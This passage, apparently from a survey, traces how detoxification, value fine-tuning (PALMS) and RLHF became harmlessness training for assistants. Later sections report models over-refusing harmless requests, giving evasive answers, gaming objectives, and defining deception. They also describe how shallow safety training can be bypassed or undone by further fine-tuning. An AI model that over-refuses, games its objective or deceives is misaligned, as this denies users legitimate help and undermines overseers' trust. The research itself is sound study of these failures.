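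*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that safety training increases implicit bias rather than leaving it unchanged. Hofmann and Bai are among the paper's four authors, so it is not fully independent of the earlier work. The paper also proposes a mechanism. When a context is ambiguous, for instance when "black" could refer to a colour or a race, models with safety training represent race less in their early layers than models without it. The researchers think the model's learned safeguards then fail to activate because the model has not recognised the text as being about race.

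Making the early layers represent race more strongly reduced the bias. Hard debiasing and nullspace projection rest on the opposite idea, that a system can't discriminate using information it doesn't have. But an assistant that has learned to avoid racial stereotypes may first need to recognise that race is relevant, so deleting information about race could remove its ability to avoid stereotypes along with the bias.

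## Fine-tuning on a small set of written values

In June 2021, OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison wrote down how GPT-3 should answer questions on sensitive subjects and fine-tuned it on 80 sample answers. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) describes their method, usually called PALMS. Filters, steering and debiasing, by contrast, all try to remove something from a model's output. PALMS grew out of work for a customer who wanted GPT-3 to behave respectfully, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

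### From positions to training examples

PALMS has seven steps:

1. Choose the topics. Solaiman and Dennison listed subjects on which a model's answers could harm people, and settled on eight categories.
2. Write a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.
3. Write questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, as in "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" Ten targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly, as in "What makes a person beautiful?"
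4. Write answers that express the positions. A professional writer did this, working from outlines for the ten targeted questions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Test it on new questions.
7. Revise the positions, questions or answers where the model still does badly, and repeat. Solaiman and Dennison completed one such round.

The answers were 40 to 340 words long. The writing guidelines called for an encyclopedic style, with no anecdotes, first person or contractions. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the model fine-tuned on them produced poorer output that seemed more biased.

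Training used the ordinary next-token loss, but the question counted for only a tenth as much as the answer:

loss = 0.1 × loss on the question + 1.0 × loss on the answer

Fine-tuning the largest model took two passes through the 80 examples in batches of four, for a total of 40 weight updates. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of the 570 gigabytes used to train GPT-3.

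Solaiman and Dennison chose the dataset's size after small trials in which the model's punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly stopped improving at about 60 examples. Those trials measured whether the model had learned the format, so they don't show how many examples it needs to learn a value.

### What the tests found

The researchers compared three versions of GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. One was the base model, one was fine-tuned on the 80 answers, and a control was fine-tuned on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Each model answered 40 test questions three times. Three people then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

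| Category | Position, in short | Base | Fine-tuned on the 80 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and violence | Oppose it, and direct people at risk to help | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | Do not diagnose or prescribe | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics | Treat beauty and likeability as subjective | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | Oppose both, including stereotypes | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Politics | Stay nonpartisan unless human rights or law are at stake | 2.38 | 3.58 |
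| Relationships | Oppose violations of consent or trust | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | Oppose illegal or nonconsensual acts | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | Oppose it | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average over the eight categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92. Each category had only 15 answers per model, so the gain of 0.21 on terrorism could easily be noise, while the gain of 1.80 on human characteristics is much less likely to be. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model was not just repeating what it had learned. But the training set's coverage of each category may still have affected the gains. Of the five targeted training questions printed in the paper, out of ten, three concern human characteristics and none concerns terrorism or sex.

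Even a typical answer from the fine-tuned model could be badly wrong. When a test question described a teacher sexually abusing a child, the model recognised the abuse and suggested telling the police, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice. The researchers picked this answer because its rating was close to the category's average.

Larger fine-tuned models received higher ratings. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, told VentureBeat that the method seemed to work properly only above about 6 billion parameters. Few people outside OpenAI had access to models that large, so few could check the result.

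Perspective's scores showed a similar pattern. Among the largest models, the base model scored highest for toxicity, followed by the control and then the fine-tuned model. Larger base models also scored higher on these questions, although size had made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts.

The control does not fully isolate the effect of the values. It was trained on news and encyclopedia text, while the values-targeted model was trained on questions with answers, and every test item was a question. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from learning to answer questions calmly, whatever values the answers express. A control trained on equally polished answers that left out the value positions would have separated the two effects. Solaiman and Dennison suggest a comparison with a dataset of opposite values.

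They also recorded the descriptive word each model used most often for each social group. In the largest model, fine-tuning changed the top word for white people from "supremacist" to "Canadians" and the top word for Muslims from "brotherhood" to "heterosexual". In two of the smaller models, it changed the top word for Muslims to "Isil" and "terrorism", which had not been the top word in either model before. Keeping only one word from hundreds of outputs makes the measure very noisy (the largest fine-tuned model's top word for men was "computer"), so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning either reduced or increased bias.

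Fine-tuning did little damage to the model's other abilities. On 18 standard tests, 11 scores fell and 6 rose, and the largest change was a drop from 78.6 to 76.6 percent on six-digit addition. But 13 of the tests were arithmetic, and none measured how well the model handled dialects, where other detoxification methods had done the most harm.

### A position instead of a score

The base GPT-3 model answered the question "Who is the most beautiful person?" by describing an old man without a wife who reaches the end of his life "healthy, wealthy and wise". When asked how to treat cancer, it recommended a diet and cast doubt on oncologists. Neither answer is rude, so a toxicity filter would be unlikely to block either one. The fine-tuned model replied that beauty depends on whom you ask, and that a cancer patient should see a doctor.

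Earlier methods tried to minimise a score, and a model can get a good toxicity score by saying nothing of substance. BlenderBot did roughly this when its filters made it change the subject. DAPT, like PALMS, fine-tuned a model on chosen text, but it selected documents for low toxicity rather than for their content. In PALMS, the examples show what a good answer contains, and a rater who knows the written position can mark down an evasive answer. Constitutional AI, a later method that trains an assistant on written principles, also starts from a statement of how the model should behave.

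The drawback is that someone has to decide what the statement says. Solaiman and Dennison write in their reasoning about injustice that "lack of a position is still a position," so staying silent doesn't avoid the decision.

### Whose values

Solaiman and Dennison raised this objection against their own work. They based the positions on US and international human rights law, which they describe as the lens they felt able to model, and OpenAI also cites Western movements for equality, such as the US civil rights movement, as a basis. Some of the positions would be contentious elsewhere. The position on health, for example, opposes non-conventional medicine, including traditional herbal medicine, as an alternative to medical treatment. The researchers also criticised one of the model's answers about marriage proposals for assuming that people marry for love.

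Solaiman and Dennison argued that no single organisation should set universal standards, and that PALMS is cheap enough for different groups to write their own. They meant the eight positions as a template. OpenAI likewise left the choice of values to its customers, within the limits of its charter.

This is a reasonable answer for a company adapting a model to one product. It is less convincing for a model that serves everyone, because somebody must still choose the default. Agreeing on values can also be hard even when training a model on them is easy. Solaiman and Dennison concede that writing datasets for many cultures would be difficult, and that a position written for a large group can marginalise minorities within it. They suspected that the method works by drawing on similar text from pretraining, in which case it would work worst for cultures that GPT-3's pretraining data barely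 covered. They also thought that nearly any position could be trained in this way, so a propagandist could use the method as easily as a human rights group could.

Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, welcomed the approach but pointed out how much labour it required and who had rated the model's answers. Of the raters, 74 percent were white and 77 percent were between 25 and 44. Their demographics matter less than they would in an opinion survey, because the raters judged whether an answer matched a given position, not whether the position was right. But Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that this judgement was still subjective.

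Johnson and colleagues also showed that GPT-3 was not neutral without fine-tuning. They had it summarise texts from several countries. Its summary of an Australian firearms law included a warning about lost liberties, and its summary of a speech by Angela Merkel in support of admitting refugees included a call for limits on immigration. The researchers chose the texts themselves and ran each test only three to five times, so these examples don't show how often such distortions occur.

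Developers can also give a model values without writing any down. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same models on two popular collections of instructions and tracked their answers on subjects such as immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with an OpenAI model that tended to give neutral answers. Training on it raised by 0.38 the probability that a small Llama model would take a neutral stance on immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutrality and made it more supportive of immigration. Later training on standard preference data changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed much the same values. With PALMS, developers at least state the positions openly, so people can dispute them.

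### Why 80 examples could be enough

Forty updates are too few to teach a model much about topics such as cancer or consent. Solaiman and Dennison speculated that GPT-3's pretraining data already contained plenty of text expressing the behaviour they wanted, and that fine-tuning made the model draw on that text more often. This would also explain why larger models gained more, since they had learned more from pretraining.

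In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 selected examples, without any reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons. Only 13 of the training examples showed the model declining all or part of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was only implied.

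"Knowledge" and "format" are vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model:

C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that P, given θ, scores at least δ on T

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P the program, including any training data it contains. Under the hypothesis, this length is small for many difficult tasks once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, close to the size of the PALMS dataset, was enough for strong performance. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions,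 so the result makes the PALMS finding plausible but does not test it.

Evidence also suggests that small datasets teach style more readily than substance. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model made far more mistakes in mathematics, but its answers won more of the head-to-head comparisons. The encyclopedic tone of PALMS could have swayed its raters in the same way.

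### Shallow changes and broad ones

Solaiman and Dennison tested their models on single questions in the same format as the training data. Some were leading questions, but the tests did not cover long conversations or deliberate attempts to undo the training. OpenAI listed robustness to real prompts as an open question.

According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, and anything that gets the model past an initial refusal can defeat it. PALMS trained the model on whole answers and not just refusals, so it may not have this exact weakness, but testing it on 40 ordinary questions can't show whether it does.

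In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions. A few hundred made the models much safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as questions about how to kill weeds.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also change a model's answers on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers, about the size of the PALMS dataset. All but one of the sets were factually defensible, and all passed OpenAI's moderation check. After training on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, the model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, moved to the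 right by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning answers moved them 0.17 to the left, and 50 answers giving diversity-focused workplace advice moved them 0.15 to the left. Even a set of answers written to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly, except that here the data looked harmless.

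Graham and colleagues found much smaller shifts in Gemma 3, an open model, and mixing in an equal amount of general data weakened the effect without removing it. They also compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt, addressing a question Solaiman and Dennison had left open. Five examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics, but fine-tuning usually produced larger shifts on other subjects. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the fine-tuned model was trained on up to 40 times as many examples.

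PALMS depended on this kind of spread because it used ten targeted answers to influence many others. It measured the spread only within its eight categories, so it would not have detected a shift in the model's views on taxation, for example.

Reading the positions would not have revealed such a shift either. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and measured how training on each value changed adherence to the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted the effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45, but this was still far below the 0.89 possible in principle.

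*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for any two subjects, what a model learns on one affects how it behaves on the other in about the same way across model families and sizes, provided that training updates every layer. Updating only the last three layers could teach the intended behaviour without spreading unsafe behaviour to other subjects.

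## How detoxification became part of harmlessness training

Between December 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published five papers that applied the work on toxic text to the training of general assistants. Toxicity became one of several faults, which also included helping with a crime, however politely and accurately. The mathematics changed less, because the usual form of RLHF has nearly the same target formula as earlier steering methods.

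### Toxicity as one test among several

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". It described a harmless assistant as one that is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. This was broader than most detoxification research, which had dealt only with offensive language. The paper added that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys an assistant has to take responsibility for the definition.

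Their main method was a long prompt. It contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything. They also used "context distillation", which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. The training minimises

loss = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the new one.

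To measure toxicity, Askell and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and sampled 25 continuations of each. They scored the continuations with an open classifier trained on data from a Jigsaw competition, and reported the average score instead of the worst of 25. Without the long prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size from 13 million to 52 billion weights. In 2020 GPT-3 had scored about the same as the small GPT-2, but that comparison used worst-of-25 scores, which did not change smoothly with size in Askell and colleagues' models either.

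Both the prompt and the distillation lowered average toxicity, and on toxic prompts they helped the largest models most. Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the task, because the prompted and distilled models were asked to complete the opening of a sentence in a "non-toxic" way, while the plain models received only the opening. In the assistant format, models also often went on to write the user's reply, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!" These replies lowered the toxicity scores by more than the prompt did, so the researchers blocked them.

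They conceded that clean fine-tuning data, steering and filters could reduce toxicity scores much further than the prompt did, but the prompt also improved large models' results on tests of helpfulness and honesty, with little loss of other abilities.

### Safety labels in LaMDA

A month later, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chatbot model with up to 137 billion weights. The researchers replaced toxicity with a set of safety objectives, based on Google's AI principles, that covered harmful suggestions and unfair bias as well as offensive language. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to make it break the objectives. Three other workers then checked each reply, which counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of them found no violation.

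The researchers used these labels to train LaMDA to judge its own drafts. CTRL had put a label before a text so that the model would write text to match. LaMDA's training examples put the label after the reply, so that the model learned to predict it. Once the model has written a draft, predicting the rating takes only a few more tokens. The program discards any draft whose predicted safety is below a threshold and picks the best of the rest by

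quality = 3 × p(sensible) + p(specific) + p(interesting)

BlenderBot's filters, by comparison, had needed a separate classifier and a canned change of subject. The Google researchers also applied the ratings to 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned the model on those.

They tested safety on 1,458 turns from the adversarial conversations that they had kept out of training.

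| Weights | Safe replies, pretrained only | Safe replies, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

The smallest fine-tuned model was safer than the largest pretrained one. For the largest model, fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe replies from 12 to 4.8 percent.

The safety score combines all the objectives, so toxicity and bias have no separate figures. Thoppilan and colleagues call this a key limitation. They also acknowledge that checking replies one at a time misses some stereotypes. Every reply can pass even if the model hardly ever mentions a woman as a chief executive, or writes a series of stories without a female villain.

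### InstructGPT and the instruction to be respectful

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's comparisons of whole answers, not on safety labels. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly across the range of toxicity. Each model generated one continuation per opening, choosing the most likely token at each step. The table shows the average Perspective score for the 175-billion-parameter models under three instructions. The middle column is GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' sample answers, without reinforcement learning.

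| Instruction | GPT-3 | Sample answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be offensive. Without either instruction, the two models were almost equally toxic. The training had evidently made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. Human raters likewise found an improvement only with the respectful instruction.

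The model fine-tuned only on sample answers was the least toxic when given no instruction, so the reinforcement learning step undid that gain. Human raters also judged that model's text the least toxic, but they liked it least and thought it fitted the prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote very short or broken continuations, which would lower its toxicity score without making it better.

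"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" measured bias with modified versions of CrowS-Pairs and Winogender. Winogender is a set of sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in a pronoun. The paper calculated how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences in a pair, expressed as entropy in bits. An even split gives 1 bit, and a split of 97 to 3 gives about 0.2.

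| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender, none | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, respectful | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, none | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, respectful | 0.362 | 0.243 |

By this measure, InstructGPT was more biased than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. The figures show no improvement, but they are poor evidence that bias got worse, because entropy ignores which sentence the model prefers. A model that strongly favours the anti-stereotype scores as badly as one that strongly favours the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the instructed models might just be more certain of their answers in general.

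OpenAI did not try to train InstructGPT to refuse. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers also dropped a label for "potentially harmful" answers because it required contractors to guess how the text would be used. For example, hateful sentences are harmful in a customer service chat but useful for training a toxicity classifier, and ToxiGen used GPT-3 to write them for that purpose.

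### Harmlessness preferences and evasive answers

In April 2022, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Yuntao Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the first of these systems to use RLHF for harmlessness. The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or to help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

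Anthropic's researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, so their standard was less explicit than Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63 percent of the time.

A reward model (the paper calls it a preference model) learns from such comparisons with the loss

loss = −ln σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where r is the score it gives a reply and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the better reply scores 2 and the worse one 1, the model gives a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer the better one, and the loss is 0.31. This is the cross-entropy loss that trained the toxicity classifiers, applied to a difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a single score can't show whether a reply is acceptable. It only ranks replies to the same prompt.

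Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful, and one trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two could learn both, and larger models did this better.

Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated answer to any slightly sensitive message. They recommended therapy if a user expressed the least displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. To score well on a harmful request, a model has to do little more than recognise it and reply that it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being useful. Workers always picked the worse reply and the conversation continued from there, so the data contained few good responses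 to harmful requests and taught the models very little about what to do besides avoid harm.

Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this. The researchers hoped to eventually build an assistant that would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They recommended asking workers to choose the best reply in future.

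The results on bias were inconclusive. The trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers could not tell whether the differences between groups had changed. This was partly because their sentiment classifier was unreliable. For example, it gave a score near zero to a neutral description of an atheist as critical of religious dogma. On a test of gender and occupation, the largest trained models had biases very similar to those of the original language models sampled at a lower temperature.

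### Written principles instead of harm labels

Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), addressed the evasive answers. It starts with an assistant trained only on helpfulness comparisons, which will therefore comply with many harmful requests. The researchers have it answer such requests, then prompt it to criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. For the reinforcement learning stage, a language model replaces the crowdworkers in judging harm, comparing pairs of answers according to the principles. People still compare answers for helpfulness.

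The rewritten answers are examples of good replies to bad requests, which the earlier data lacked. The researchers wanted a model that explains its objections instead of avoiding the subject. Like PALMS, the method lets others see and dispute the developer's position, although the principles are open to interpretation and much still depends on how the model applies them.

### The formula shared by RLHF and steering

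The steering methods started from the product p(x) · p(a | x), the language model's probability for a text times the probability that the text is, say, not toxic. The usual RLHF objective has a known best solution that is a similar product, although RLHF changes the model's weights by trial and error.

In RLHF, developers look for a model π that earns a high reward r without moving too far from the model p that they started with. They maximise

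J(π) = average of r(x) over texts from π − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The number β sets the penalty for moving away. The KL divergence is the average of log[ π(x) / p(x) ] over texts from π, so both terms fit into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) · log[ π(x) / ( p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) ]

The expression p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) does not add up to 1 over all texts. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

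π*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result by treating the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that training approximates the updated distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the solution with β written out, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

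Now let the reward be the logarithm of a classifier's probability, r(x) = log p(a | x). Then exp(r(x)/β) is p(a | x) raised to the power 1/β, and

π*(x) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)^(1/β)

This is the steering formula with strength ω = 1/β. When β is 1, it is the product that the steering methods started from. In the earlier example, the second sentence was half as likely as the first under the language model but nine times as likely to be non-toxic. With β at 1, the second sentence becomes 4.5 times as likely as the first. With β at 0.5 it becomes 40.5 times as likely, and with β at 2 it becomes 1.5 times as likely.

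DExperts fits the same scheme. If the reward is the log of the ratio of the expert's probability for a text to the anti-expert's, then β = 0.5 corresponds to the strength of 2 that DExperts used.

Developers can also use a toxicity classifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, did this with a hate speech classifier and two chat models. On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic replies fell from 0.13 to 0.10 for a 3-billion-parameter RedPajama model and from 0.10 to 0.08 for a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model. Ordinary fine-tuning on replies that argue against hate speech did as well or slightly better, which suggests that reinforcement learning has no particular advantage for detoxification when its reward is only a toxicity score.

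### Where the match fails

The formula for RLHF applies to whole texts, while GeDi and DExperts apply theirs to one token at a time. Suppose a model begins half its sentences with "Frankly" and half with "Yesterday", and 90 percent of the "Frankly" sentences turn out toxic, compared with 10 percent of the others. If a filter removes every toxic sentence, only 10 percent of those that remain begin with "Frankly". A steering method that scores only the first word would not favor either one, since neither is rude. In RLHF, the reward is given at the end of the answer, but training can use it to change the probability of the first word. FUDGE's classifier for unfinished texts was also meant to make early word choices depend on how the whole text was likely to turn out.

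A toxicity reward also has a fixed maximum, because the logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero. Once a text is certainly harmless, it can't score any higher, so an empty pleasantry can score as well as a good answer. A score learned from comparisons can keep rising as an answer becomes clearer or more useful, as long as people prefer such answers. Anthropic's early harmlessness data removed most of this benefit, because a flat refusal already scored close to the best available.

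The solution π* is also only a target, and practical training stops far short of it. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If people prefer one answer to another by three to one, the formula multiplies the preferred answer's relative probability by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. A model that reached this target would give practically the same top-scoring answer every time. Bai and colleagues used a smaller weight of 0.001. The divergence in their experiments usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward, equivalent to a preference of 52.5 to 47.5 percent. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

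Stopping training is therefore often what keeps the model near its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) supports the Bayesian reading but notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. The penalty also doesn't reliably protect a model's other abilities. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β a hundredfold in a small InstructGPT, the model's reward fell considerably, yet it still did not fully recover its lost performance on two reading tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better.

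RLHF changes the model's weights. This saves computation during generation, but users can't adjust the change or switch it off as they can with steering.

### From judging a text to judging a request

A toxicity classifier usually sees only the text it scores, but an assistant's developers also have to consider what the user asked for. Perspective would give "Mix the two liquids slowly" the same score whether the user had asked for a recipe or for help making explosives, although only the second answer is dangerous. As assistants became more capable, competent help with a harmful project became a bigger concern than insults. Developers could also train the model to decline such requests.

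Developers kept many of the older tools for this new aim. For example, Facebook had collected bot-adversarial conversations in 2020 to make BlenderBot safer. Bai and colleagues used them to check their reward models, which gave significantly lower scores to the replies that Facebook's workers had marked as harmful. DeepMind used them in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which automated the crowdworkers' work. One copy of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, generated messages meant to provoke a second copy acting as a chatbot. A version with 1.4 billion weights, fine-tuned on the Facebook conversations, classified each reply as offensive or not in context.

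Automated testing can cover far more messages than people could write. But it is circular in the same way as the Perspective experiments, because it finds only failures that the classifier can detect. For example, a calm and accurate answer to a dangerous question would probably pass a test for offensiveness.

Filters around the model survived too. Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests without training on any. They recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary helpfulness requests and measured how far a new request x lay from them:

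distance(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and Σ describes how the activations vary and correlate. A refined version of this distance separated harmful from ordinary requests with an AUC of about 0.85, and adding ten examples of harmful requests raised this to 0.94. Such a detector responds to how unusual a request is as much as to how harmful it is, so it could flag a harmless request written in a dialect that was rare among the ordinary requests, much as toxicity classifiers did with African-American English.

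### Refusals as the new false positives

A toxicity classifier that flagged "I am a gay man" produced a false positive. The equivalent error in an assistant is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Early examples were the exaggerated advice to seek therapy and the refusals to explain how to kill weeds in the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. By 2023 the problem was common enough that researchers built a dedicated test for it, XSTest.

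Mistakenly refusing harmless requests matters more because harmful requests are rare, just as mistakenly flagging harmless comments mattered more for Perspective because toxic comments were rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is harmful, and that an assistant refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 95 harmful and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. A developer who tested the assistant only on harmful requests would measure a 95 percent success rate.

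A low score for toxicity or harm is therefore not enough to show that an assistant works. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a separate test for wrongly refusing harmless requests. The older benchmarks had no equivalent, so a model that answered every RealToxicityPrompts opening with a remark about the weather would have scored very well.

### Whether training removes the toxic behaviour

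The formula for π* suggests that preference training makes toxic text less likely but not impossible. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by exp(r(x)/β), which is never zero for a finite reward, so any text the starting model could write remains possible. A prompt that makes abuse very likely under the starting model can offset part of the reduction. The formula describes the ideal solution, so only experiments can show what happens inside a real network.

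Bai and colleagues found indirect evidence in how their models changed during training. For much of training, reward rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They showed that small adjustments to the original distribution should produce this pattern, and noted that the learning curves resembled those from picking the best of several samples. They conjectured that in this range training might be concentrating the model on some of its existing behaviours rather than teaching it new ones.

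*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF, had made it less toxic. The paper found that the model had learned to bypass the abilities behind its toxic output but had not lost them, and that a simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back. GPT-2 is small and old, so the exact mechanism may not carry over to current assistants.

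Scalena and colleagues measured how much each word of a prompt influenced a model's reply. In their larger models, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on arguments against hate speech reduced toxicity by similar amounts. The fine-tuning spread influence more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning hardly changed the pattern. These experiments were preliminary, and an unchanged pattern of influence does not show that the model kept its ability to produce toxic text.

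Recent behavioural tests support the same conclusion. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, training on mathematics weakened the models' refusals without teaching them anything harmful, so the ability to comply must have survived the refusal training. System prompts that Kini and colleagues used to encourage toxicity had much the same effect as the instruction to be offensive had on InstructGPT four years earlier.

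## Did alignment researchers see content filtering as a testbed or a distraction?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, and many of them worry most about future systems that could escape human control. Some thought that keeping a language model from writing abuse was useful practice for that problem, while others thought it was a distraction. The dispute mixed three questions:

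- Is preventing an insult the same technical problem as preventing a catastrophe?
- Would methods that work on today's models still work on a system that understands the people overseeing it?
- Does work on offensive content take money, attention and the word "safety" away from research on the larger danger?

These questions can have different answers. For example, someone could think the problem is the same and still expect the solutions to fail on more capable systems.

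### Offensive text as a designer's mistake

Early writing on alignment mostly imagined agents that act in the physical world, such as a cleaning robot. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind considered systems that only produce text. They attributed several kinds of bad behaviour to misspecification, a gap between what designers intended and what they built. One of their examples is training on web text, since it contains prejudice and errors that no designer wants a model to learn. On this account, abusive output has the same origin as deception, manipulation and "objective gaming", in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective.

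These faults share an origin, but some are harder to correct than others. Kenton and colleagues adapted their definition of deception from research on animal signals. Under this definition, a system deceives a person if the person responds to a signal as though X were true, the response benefits the system, and X is false. The benefit can be just a lower loss or a higher reward, so the system need not intend to deceive. An annotator can mark down an insult, but will give a successful deception a good mark. Kenton and colleagues thought that training on human preferences might discourage manipulation, but only if the people judging the system could avoid being manipulated themselves.

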